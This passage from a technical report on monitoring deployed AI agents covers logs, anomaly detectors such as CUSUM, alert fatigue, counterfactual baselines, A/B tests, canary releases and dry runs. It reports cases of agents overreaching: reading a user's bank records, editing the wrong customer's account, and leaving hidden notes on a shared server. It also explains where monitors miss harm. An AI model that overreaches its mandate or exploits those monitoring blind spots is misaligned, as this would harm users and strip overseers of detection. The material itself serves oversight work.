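An agent can invade someone's privacy without changing any data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's goals. In one, the agent read the user's bank activity to help plan a travel budget. Comparing the bank's records before and after would show no change, so the operator needs a log of who read what.

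Messages are even harder to check. If the support agent emails Reed and mentions Reid's unpaid bill, the email system will hold one new message to the right customer, as the task requires, so only someone who read the text would see the harm.

### Systems that belong to someone else

These checks are easiest on systems the operator controls. When an agent acts on someone else's system, the operator can usually see what left its own network but not what happened next.

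| Question | What the operator can see alone | What the other party must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent get in? | Address, time, credential used and the reply | Access records showing what it opened or copied |
| Did it change anything? | The text or file it sent, and any public page that shows the result | Old and new contents of private records |
| Did it slow the service? | Number of requests and response times | Total load and the effect on other users |
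| Did anyone rely on it? | Replies sent to the operator | What staff or customers did as a result |

The operator can sometimes see more of an agent's effects by rereading a public page after the agent edits it. This would not have helped with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because only the police could see where their website had put it.

The operator can arrange access in advance with a regular supplier or customer. The other company could store the operator's run identifiers and send a daily list of changes made with the agent's credential for the operator to check against the action log. It could also agree to report unusual load.

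An agent may also touch systems whose owners have not agreed to let the operator inspect them. If the operator suspects damage to one of these systems, it should not send an agent back in to look, since that could be another unauthorised intrusion. It can instead send the owner the times, network addresses, account names and text involved, so that the owner can search its own records. Without those details, the owner would not know what to look for.

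## Anomaly detection

Unlike a rule or a check on a system, anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to anticipate the harm. Software measures past runs to establish what is normal, scores each new run by how far it departs from that, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. This works only if harmful runs look unusual. A mass deletion usually does, but an edit to the wrong customer's account may not.

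### Scoring one run at a time

The simplest detector sets a threshold on a count, such as deletions per run. If none of the support agent's last 20,000 runs deleted more than three records, an alert at ten deletions would catch an agent that emptied a table and would rarely go off otherwise. It would miss the edit to Reid's account, which deleted nothing.

An operator can also set the threshold at a percentile of past scores. *AegisUI* (2026), a study of harmful content in the user interfaces that agents produce, sets one detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for normal examples. This fixes the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that a method flags, at about 5%. The support company, with 20,000 tickets a month, would get about 1,000 false alarms a month.

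A detector can combine several measurements into a distance from past runs. It takes the difference between each value and its past average, divides by the standard deviation (the typical spread of past values), and combines the results:

distance = √(average of ((value − past average) / standard deviation)²)

Suppose support runs average 30 steps with a standard deviation of 6, and four record changes with a standard deviation of 1. Reed's ticket took 32 steps and four record changes, so its distance from the average is 0.24. A run that took 90 steps and changed 60 records would have a distance of about 40. Reed's ticket looks normal because neither measurement shows whose account the agent changed.

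*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) applies this formula to several thousand numbers read from inside the model at each step, and scores a run by its most unusual step. An operator that uses a model through another company's service usually can't read those numbers.

Other detectors define distance differently. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a run as anomalous if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. An autoencoder learns to compress normal runs into a few numbers and reconstruct the runs from those numbers, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a run is unlike the ones it trained on. In *AegisUI*, the isolation forest missed harmful items whose measurements all lay within the normal range, such as interfaces where an attacker had reworded one or two buttons.

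### Learning the order of tool calls

A run can contain a normal number of steps in an abnormal order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from normal runs which tools come before which others. It then tests each new run in two stages, with a structural check of whether the sequence fits the learned order and a semantic check of whether the steps make sense together. In one of the paper's examples, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. Choosing a department before looking up the symptoms would fail the structural check. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the structural check but fail the semantic one.

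The structural check would probably pass Reed's ticket too, since agents often make two edits in a row. A semantic check might catch the second edit if it compared the account with the request.

The order of log events is a strong signal for some harms and nearly useless for others. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) tested LogBERT, an existing model that learns sequences of log events. When a malicious website lured agents into following link after link, LogBERT flagged 97% of the affected runs and 5% of the normal ones. When a hidden instruction changed an agent's behaviour but not the order of events, it flagged 73% of the affected runs and 72% of the normal ones.

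### Adding up small shifts with CUSUM

Scoring runs separately can miss a change that is too small to stand out in any of them. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations over time. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) traces it to a chart that Page published in 1954. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes it for deciding when a change in an AI system's behaviour needs attention. It uses the formula

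Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with C₀ = 0

where xₜ is the latest measurement and *k* is an allowance set a little above the normal average. While nothing has changed, most measurements fall below *k* and the sum keeps returning to zero. After a lasting rise, the excess accumulates until the sum passes an alarm threshold, *h*.

Suppose the support company counts daily edits to accounts other than the one on the ticket. Normally there are about seven a day, such as requested edits to a spouse's account. On day 5, a new model version raises the average to about 11. The company has set *k* at 9 and *h* at 10.

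| Day | Edits | Edits − 9 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | +3 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | +1 | 6 |
| 8 | 13 | +4 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | +2 | 12 (alarm) |

CUSUM raises the alarm on the fifth day of the new version. A fixed alert at 15 edits, about three standard deviations above the normal average, would never have gone off.

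A higher *h* makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Operators can choose *h* by the average run length, the average number of measurements before a false alarm. According to a classical result, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average run length, once that length is large. The result assumes that operators know how the measurements behave before and after the change, which they rarely do in practice. Pan and colleagues add that successive measurements from a live system are often related. For example, a busy week for house moves could raise the count for several days even though nothing is wrong.

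*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends CUSUM for subtle, gradual changes, and cites a study that used it to investigate AI's declining performance on COVID-19 audio recordings. CUSUM suits agents that do a lot of similar work, but it needs enough measurements. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a replay of recorded agent runs in sequences of only four tasks. A sequential test raised an alarm in 31 of the 48 sequences, after 2.68 tasks on average, and the other 17 ended without an alarm. The paper concludes that short deployments also need access limits and checks while the agent runs.

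The agent's pace also matters. CUSUM subtracts its allowance once per measurement, so it works the same way whether measurements arrive every second or every day. Many monitoring systems instead compare new data with a moving average in which older data fades over a fixed time, but an hour may cover thousands of actions by one agent and none by another. *Bistable by Construction* warns that such baselines can fail when the agent acts faster or slower than the designers expected.

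Even CUSUM would not reveal the support agent's usual five bad edits a month. The company also gets about 200 harmless edits of the same kind each month, and random variation alone would change that number by about 14 from month to month.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 runs, 20 of them harmful, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector flags 18 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 0.18% of its alerts are real. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

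precision = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Better recall would hardly help, because catching every harmful run would add only two real alerts. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones.

For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 18 false alarms in the million runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.0018%. By the rule of three, showing that a detector meets this rate would require testing it on about 167,000 runs known to be harmless without a single false alarm.

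Applying the detector only to runs where harm is more likely improves these figures. Suppose 20,000 of the million runs involve an irreversible action, such as a payment or an email to a customer, and these include 15 of the 20 harmful runs.

| | All runs | Runs with an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Runs checked | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful runs among them | 20 | 15 |
| Real alerts at 90% recall | 18 | 13.5 |
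| False alerts at a 1% false-alarm rate | 10,000 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.18% | 6.3% |
| False-alarm rate at which half would be real | 0.0018% | 0.07% |

At five minutes per alert, narrowing the population this way cuts the work from about 835 hours to 18. It also misses about a quarter of the real alerts, because five harmful runs are never checked. The edit to Reid's account might well be one of them, since the company can reverse it until the next invoice goes out. Narrowing makes sense if the runs left out do less damage and some other method covers them.

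### Alert fatigue

The arithmetic so far assumes that staff read every alert with equal care. But people tend to pay less attention to alerts when most of them are false, a problem known as alert fatigue that is familiar in hospitals and security teams. Only 18 of the 10,018 alerts here are real, so dismissing every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert would see a real one about every six working days.

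Google's Bigtable engineers missed important alerts because of alert fatigue. Fatigue may also help explain OpenAI's decision about the port sweep on 27 June, since it is more tempting to accept an innocent explanation for an alert when many earlier alerts had one.

Planted harmful runs can test reviewers as well as monitors. If reviewers recognise only two-thirds of the planted runs in their queue, they would probably recognise about 12 of the detector's 18 real alerts, and a better detector would not correct their misses. The operator can also group alerts that share a cause, so that a change to one tool leads to one investigation instead of hundreds of alerts.

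Another option is for staff to read a fixed number of runs each day, chosen by the detector. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector this way, to rank runs for human review. They also point out that someone could use a cheap detector to find failing runs and quietly discard them, which is another reason to keep dismissed alerts on file.

### What recent experiments found

Experiments on agent runs differ greatly in what they count as an anomaly and in how common it is in their data. The table gives results from several experiments, some of which are calculated from published figures and rounded. "Natural" means the anomaly arose while an agent was working, and "planted" means the researchers created it.

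| Test | Anomalies | Share of test runs | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrajAD* | Planted errors, loops and needless steps | 50% | 82% | 17% |
| *OpenClawBench* | Natural lapses, such as acting on weak evidence | 15% | 81% | 7% |
| Pathak and colleagues, stock-market assistant | Natural errors, repeated calls and wrong paths | 62% | 96% | 3% |
| Pathak and colleagues, research assistant | Natural errors, repeated calls and wrong paths | 64% | 98% | 24% |
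| Solomon and colleagues, malicious website | Planted | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Solomon and colleagues, poisoned database | Planted | 50% | 61% | 65% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Natural failures, mostly giving up early | 90% | 63% | 10% |

Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 3%, would produce more than 30,000 false alarms in a million runs.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took correct runs, inserted an error into each, and had a model complete the rest. Their detector, a small language model trained on these examples, reached 83% precision, but half of the test runs were anomalous. If 20 runs in a million were harmful, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce about 170,000 alerts, of which 16 would be real.

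*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) provides more realistic evidence because nobody planted the anomalies in its 31,264 runs. Another model labelled the anomalies, and 9.3% of the runs that passed their task still counted as anomalous. The three detectors in the main comparison were all language models with 81% recall, but their precision ranged from 24% to 66%. The researchers had trained the most precise one on labelled examples from the same kind of task.

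People also disagree about what is anomalous. Two human annotators gave different verdicts on 7% of a 300-run sample from *OpenClawBench*. A test with labels that uncertain cannot show whether a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.0018%.

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, got the highest recall with a method that draws a boundary around normal runs. The task was easier than it sounds because they labelled as anomalous any run that used the same agent or tool twice, and the detector's measurements included the numbers of steps and tool calls. The anomalies it missed were mostly short runs that took a wrong path while every measurement stayed in its normal range. This is worrying for an operator because the edit to Reid's account is also a silent mistake in a run of ordinary length.

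The failures Naagarajan and Streif studied were natural too, but in most of them the agent stopped before it had finished. At a 10% false-alarm rate, they report a precision of 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% do. Both figures imply recall of about 63%. Their results were weaker on failures without any tool error, where a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

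*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a small simulation in which a monitor flagged all seven agents whose behaviour the researchers had shifted and none of the ten normal ones. The shifts were large, putting the agents at 3.3 to 8.3 times the alert threshold. With only ten normal agents, the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%. When the researchers calculated the baseline another way, the monitor gave milder warnings about three of the normal agents.

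The experiments mostly measure how well detectors find failed, wasteful or manipulated runs. Few of the anomalies resemble side effects in runs that otherwise go well, such as an overwritten record in a stranger's account, so an operator should expect lower recall for such side effects.

### When harm does not look unusual

A detector trained on past runs treats whatever the agent did in them as normal. If the support agent has confused similar names since launch, the past runs include that mistake. Some bad examples do not necessarily ruin a detector. Naagarajan and Streif found that theirs remained useful when about 30% of the supposedly good runs were failures. But a detector is more likely to learn a mistake as normal if the agent makes it in much the same way each time.

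Selecting only successful runs for the baseline does not solve this. The company would count Reed's ticket as a success, and the 9.3% figure from *OpenClawBench* shows that a passing result is weak evidence of a sound run. A safer baseline would use runs whose effects someone has checked in the systems themselves. Checking is slow, but Naagarajan and Streif report stable results with as few as five trusted runs, so a narrow task may not need many.

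Harm can also be a small part of every run. Suppose the agent verifies each new address with an outside company's service and puts unnecessary load on it by sending 40 requests where one would do. No run stands out, because the agent does this in every run. CUSUM would not help either if the agent had behaved this way from the start, since there would be no change to detect.

A new model version or tool causes the opposite problem, because normal behavior can then look unusual. When Solomon and colleagues gave a travel-planning system a weather-checking tool, their detector's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording an agent's description raised it only to 27%. At the support company, a rise to 89% would take false alarms from about 5,000 a month to 17,800, in the weeks when a new kind of harm is most likely to appear.

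The company could retrain the detector on the new version's runs, but these may contain the new harm. It could first give the new version a small share of tickets, check their effects closely, and retrain only on the runs that pass. An adaptive baseline, which updates itself, avoids this work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites evidence that monitors with adaptive baselines detect several kinds of drift faster than fixed thresholds do. However, an adaptive baseline can also come to treat a harm as normal if the harm grows slowly or lasts long enough. Agents at OpenAI used their first message board for weeks, which could have been long enough for a detector with an adaptive baseline to treat their messages as normal traffic.

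Legitimate runs may vary so much that harmful ones do not stand out. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that an agent given the same task twice may call different tools and follow a different path. Runs vary even more when the agent handles address changes, refunds and complaints. A broad baseline of normal behavior will accept almost anything, while a tight one will flag ordinary refunds because most tickets are not refunds.

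Separate baselines for each type of task reduce this problem. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, failing runs tended to be longer than successful ones for an airline agent but slightly shorter for a retail agent. A single limit on length would have misjudged one of them. But each baseline then draws on fewer past runs, and rare types of task may have hardly any.

### Finding what no rule covers

Because of these weaknesses, an absence of alerts does not prove that an agent is doing no harm, but the alerts a detector does raise can still be useful. *TraceAegis* argues that hand-written rules take a lot of work and still leave gaps, and a detector can cover some of those gaps because nobody has to anticipate the event. On the paper's own benchmark, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in each of two settings, its detector had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, with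 a maximum of 1). The researchers constructed those abnormal runs, but the detector also identified attacks by a technology company's internal security testers.

Solomon and colleagues trained their detector only on normal runs, and it still caught 94% of the runs in which a malicious website trapped the agent. But they used examples of the attack to choose the alert threshold, so the test was not completely blind.

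OpenAI's 19 July alert about unusual requests is some evidence for anomaly detection from outside a benchmark. There may also have been an earlier signal. In May, a count of the files each run uploaded to the package server would probably have looked strange, even if no one had thought to forbid agents from leaving each other notes.

A detector can be useful even when most of its alerts are false. With 63% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, reviewers would find about six times as many failures by reading flagged runs as by reading the same number at random. An operator that pays people to read a sample of logs could use a detector to select most of the sample and choose the rest at random.

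## Comparing with what would have happened without the agent

Anomaly detection misses a harm that occurs in every run, such as the support agent's 40 requests to an address-checking service where one would do. Comparing the agent's tickets with ones that employees handled would reveal this harm, because the employees' tickets serve as a baseline for what would have happened without the agent.

This approach fits a well-known definition of harm, the "counterfactual comparative" account. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that, under this definition, a decision harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Reid would have been better off if the agent had left his account alone, so the edit harmed him even though it ran without error. The definition is difficult to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without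 the edit.

### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers worked on this problem in small simulated worlds before language-model agents came into wide use. Their agents learned by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for completing a task. To discourage side effects, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

score = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

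The number β sets how heavily a side effect is penalized. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), most methods at the time used a world in which the agent did nothing as the baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared three baselines and found that a poor choice can teach an agent to do damage.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In one test world, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and this baseline counts that change against the agent. Under two of the three distance measures tested, agents avoided the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. An operator makes a similar mistake if it attributes every difference between two copies of a live database to the agent.

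The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. The customer also eats the sushi in that world, so the agent gets no blame. However, this baseline caused problems in another test. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall that will break it, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

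The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest step. Comparing against it penalizes the agent once for lifting the vase, which removes the reason to put it back, but can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact right after that step, and by the time it falls, skipping the latest step would make no difference because the vase would already be on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by projecting both versions of the world forward at each step, so that the vase breaks only in the version where the agent put it on the belt.

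| Baseline | What it gets wrong | Example at the support company |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Blames the agent for changes it did not cause | An employee corrects an address during the agent's run |
| Inaction | Counts wanted changes as deviations for as long as they last | The agent cancels a duplicate order that would otherwise have gone out |
| Stepwise inaction | Excuses delayed harm, unless someone projects both versions forward | The agent schedules a job that will delete accounts next month |

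The flaw in the inaction baseline matters less to an operator that only measures harm than to one that uses the measurements to train or select agents, but delayed harm matters to both.

### Attainable utility preservation

Researchers also need a measure of distance from the baseline. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The method replaces the task reward R with

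R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Q is the most reward the agent could still earn on one of *n* other goals after taking the action or doing nothing, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

Suppose there are three other goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Walking through the vase changes these values to 10, 4 and 9, so the penalty is 7 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses 0.67 × 7/30, or about 0.16, from a task reward of 1. Walking around the vase would be better for the agent if the detour reduced its reward by less than that.

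The formula penalises gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because an agent that disabled its own off switch would become better able to pursue almost any goal. The simplest version still failed a test with an off switch because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The worlds were small grids, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested their agent in a game with billions of possible states. It caused 39% of an ordinary agent's side effects on one task, but about three quarters of them on another.

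Recent work has applied parts of the idea to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q values with scores from other models and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) instead trains agents on examples of actions they must not take. None of its variants learned to ask the user when a contact was ambiguous, which the support agent needed to do if it could not tell Reed from Reid. Neither approach lets an operator measure what a deployed agent has already done, but every practical comparison also requires choosing between baselines.

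### Without the agent, but with what instead?

"Without the agent" can mean that someone else does the work or that nobody does. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that the default action is part of the question, and that different questions need different defaults. Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which doing nothing is a bad default. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes, so compared with that baseline, the agent would not be blamed for spilling coffee all over the car.

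*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retailer's experiments with AI customer-service agents. In one experiment, the comparison group got an automatic reply that no customer service was available, and in another it got a human agent. An AI agent could easily look good compared with the automatic reply and poor compared with the human agent.

Suppose the support company's agent damages five strangers' records a month while handling 20,000 tickets, and employees would have damaged two on the same tickets. The agent then damages three more records a month than employees would, which is the relevant number for deciding whether to keep it. The company has to repair all five, which is the increase compared with nobody handling the tickets.

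### Assigning cases at random

The most reliable way to estimate the baseline is to randomly assign some cases to the agent and others to employees. Apart from the agent's involvement, the two groups then differ only by chance, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the agent. Technology companies call this an A/B test.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled routine chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same issue within seven days. But it substantially lowered customers' ratings of the routine chats, which made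 up less than 10% of the total. Across all chats, the quality of service did not change much.

The experiment found a harm that would not have been visible from chat times alone, but it measured outcomes only for the customer in the chat. If the agent had edited someone else's account, those outcomes would not have shown it. Also, only 17% of chats were rated.

The company should count each ticket in the group it was originally assigned to. If the agent passes difficult tickets to employees and the company counts those as employees' work, the agent will look better than it is.

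Alibaba gave the agent to all workers the day after the 17-day experiment ended, so no group remained for comparison if a harm took longer to appear. An operator can avoid this by keeping a holdout, a small group of customers or offices that goes without the agent for months after the release. But the holdout misses any benefits, and the operator has to keep enough employees doing the work the old way.

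### How many cases a rare harm needs

Random assignment works poorly for rare harms because it needs so many cases. The approximate number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate of harm without the agent and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agent makes no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size given.

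Suppose the agent doubles the rate from 1 harmful event in 10,000 cases to 2. The term in square brackets is about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so each group needs roughly 235,000 cases. The company would expect about 24 harmful events in the group without the agent and 47 in the group with it. The table shows how long this would take if the support company split its 20,000 monthly tickets evenly between the groups.

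| Harm without the agent | Harm with the agent | Cases per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 | 1 week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 2 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 122,000 | 1 year |

The last row matches the support company's figures of two damaged records a month from employees and five from the agent. Few companies would leave an agent unchanged for a year to finish an experiment. A small holdout makes the wait longer. If only 5% of tickets stay with employees, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would take about seven years.

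These numbers also depend on the company finding every harmful event. If it finds half of them in each group, it needs twice as many cases. Finding a larger share in one group than in the other is a worse problem. If the agent's edits go into a detailed log and employees' edits do not, the agent could look more harmful only because its mistakes are easier to find. The company should therefore use the same check on the database for both groups.

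Limiting the experiment to risky cases gives employees far fewer tickets to check, but it may not make the experiment any shorter. Suppose every stray edit comes from the 5% of tickets where another customer has a similar name. Harm is 20 times as common among these tickets as among all tickets, so each group needs only about 12,000 of them. But the company gets just 1,000 such tickets a month, so the experiment still takes two years.

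It is usually better to measure something more common that tends to precede the harm, such as any edit outside the customer's request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* showed with only 201 tasks that DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes more often than GPT-5.4 (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 8.9 to 24.8 percentage points). But a change may reduce harmless unauthorised writes without reducing the harmful ones.

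### Releasing in stages

An operator can limit the damage from an unproven agent by first giving it only a small share of cases, which is often called a canary release. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical sequence: tests on stored scenarios, simulations, a dry run next to the existing system, a canary release, and finally full deployment. The team deploys the agent fully only after testing its monitoring and its ability to roll back.

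Unlike live comparisons, tests before release let the operator repeat the same task. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business tasks and compared the database before and after each run. No model did damage on every run of any task. Among the models used to develop the test, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on tasks where the model was known to cause it. In 5 of 32 runs of one task, Claude Opus 4.6 pushed through a change that needed a board's approval. Comparing two versions of an agent on one run each would reveal very little, and even 16 runs would have about a 6% chance of missing a fault that appears 16% of the time.

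Canary releases catch frequent faults quickly but mostly miss rare ones. Suppose the support agent handles 1% of tickets for a month, or 200 tickets. If it damages a record on one ticket in 20, it would damage about ten, and the company would probably notice, but if it does so on one in 4,000, there is a 95% chance that it would damage none. Each stage also needs to last long enough for delayed harm to appear, which in Reid's case is at least until the next invoice.

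### Dry runs

In a dry run, or "shadow mode", the agent works on real cases but its actions do not take effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends blocking all external writes and irreversible actions at this stage. At the support company, an employee would handle Reed's ticket while software recorded the changes the agent tried to make. The record would include an edit to Reid's account that the employee did not make.

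Because the comparison is on the same ticket, the company doesn't need hundreds of thousands of cases to separate the agent's effect from chance. It does need people to look at the differences, many of which will be harmless. The dry run also shows rare mistakes before they hurt anyone, if it covers enough tickets to include some.

Live inputs seem to reveal faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) used embodied agents, such as robots, as a case study. In its experiments, isolated tests caught 60% of the faulty upgrades detected before activation, and dry runs on live inputs caught the other 40%. The isolated tests never revealed unstable retries, which depended on live timing.

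A dry run becomes less realistic after the first blocked action. If the software returns "success" for the address change and the agent then looks up the account, the agent will find the old address and may retry the change, which it would never do in a real run. Blocking writes also prevents automatic consequences, such as the database marking Reid's card as unverified. If the dry run lets the agent read from outside services, the agent will still send the 40 requests to the address-checking service.

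One way to avoid these problems is to simulate the tools. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations, removing the old model's reply and having a new model write another. To try this with agents, OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents and had a separate model simulate the tools. That model could see the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. Eventually, when another model was given a real run and a simulated one, it picked out the real one only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

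*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports how well OpenAI predicted the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in chat. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around tenfold. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation for GPT-5.4 predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult test prompts. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Simulation can also miss side effects that depend on details the simulator leaves out, such as a second customer in the database with a similar name.

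### When random assignment is not possible

Sometimes an operator has already released an agent in one place and not in another. It can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change where the agent arrived with the change where it did not:

effect = (after − before, with the agent) − (after − before, without the agent)

Suppose the support company introduces the agent only for its northern customers and counts how many invoices per 10,000 the post office returns as undeliverable.

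| Region | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, with the agent | 20 | 33 | +13 |
| South, without the agent | 22 | 27 | +5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +8 |

If we looked only at the north, we would attribute all 13 extra returns to the agent, which is the mistake of using the starting state as the baseline. Returns also rose by 5 in the south, perhaps because more people moved house, so we estimate that the agent caused 8. The count of returns would include Reid's invoice if the new occupant at the wrong address sent it back, even though Reid never contacted the agent.

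The method works only if, without the agent, returns would have risen by the same amount in both regions. The company can't test this directly, but it can check whether returns in the two regions moved together in the months before the release. If returns were already rising faster in the north, the estimate of the agent's effect would include part of that older trend.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used this method on open-source projects that had started accepting code from agents. They matched 401 projects with no visible earlier use of AI coding tools to 606 similar projects without agents, and 117 projects that already used such tools to 73 others. After projects adopted agents, warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18%, and code complexity, which makes code harder to maintain, rose by about 39%.

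The usual measure of success does not show this side effect. An earlier study found that project maintainers accepted 84% of the changes that the agent Claude Code proposed, but each change can be acceptable while the project as a whole becomes harder to work on. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that a previous study of Cursor, an AI code editor, found persistent rises of 30% in warnings and 41% in complexity, so the pattern does not depend on one set of projects.

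The sizes of these effects are less certain. In projects that already used AI tools, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before they adopted their first agent, and the rise in warnings could have been due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues call the early differences concerning but not widespread enough to show a clear trend before adoption. Agents probably did increase complexity, but the true increase could be well below 39%.

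If no single region resembles the north, the company can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other regions that together tracked the north closely before the release. Suppose 60% of the southern rate plus 40% of the western rate followed the northern rate over the previous two years. If the west went from 17 returns to 21, the mix went from 20 to 24.6, and the estimated effect in the north is 33 − 24.6 = 8.4. The company can test the method by pretending that another region received the agent. If it finds an apparent effect of 8 there too, the northern estimate is weak evidence that the agent caused the change. A company that releases an agent everywhere on the same day has no comparison regions for either method.

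### When the agent's effects reach the comparison group

All these comparisons assume that the agent affects only the group that has it. If its effects also reach the comparison group, which statisticians call interference, the comparison can hide a side effect completely.

Suppose the support company randomly divides its customers into two equal groups and lets the agent handle tickets only from the first. The agent sometimes edits the account of a customer other than the one it is helping, and that customer, like Reid, is equally likely to be in either group. If the company counts damaged records by owner, it will find about the same number in both groups and wrongly conclude that the agent does no harm.

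The company could instead use the run identifiers in its logs to match each damaged record to the ticket that caused it. Where it can't trace the cause, it can assign whole regions with separate databases to each group, so that stray edits stay inside the group. Assigning by region reduces statistical power. Ten regions give far less information than 20,000 customers assigned individually, because customers in the same region share staff, postal service and local events.

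Shared systems cause the same problem. If the agent slows the customer database, employees' tickets slow down too, and comparing response times shows little difference. The outage of OpenAI's package service would have looked similar, since a failed server is unavailable to every workload that relies on it.

Interference can also improve results in the comparison group. In the Alibaba experiment, workers who supervised the agent paid closer attention to their other chats, and the service in those chats improved. Comparing the agent's chats with the same workers' other chats would therefore have overestimated the damage to ratings. Because Alibaba had assigned workers rather than individual chats, Wang, Zhu and colleagues could measure this spillover separately. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* mentions other ways interference can arise for retailers, such as treated customers sharing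 information with untreated ones.

Another design switches the agent on for the whole company one week and off the next. This prevents one customer group from affecting another at the same time, but delayed harm is then counted in the wrong week. If the agent overwrites an address on Friday, an invoice may be missed the following week, when employees handle everything. Kohavi's textbook on online experiments lists both such "carryover effects" and network interactions among the common pitfalls.

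### Guardrail metrics

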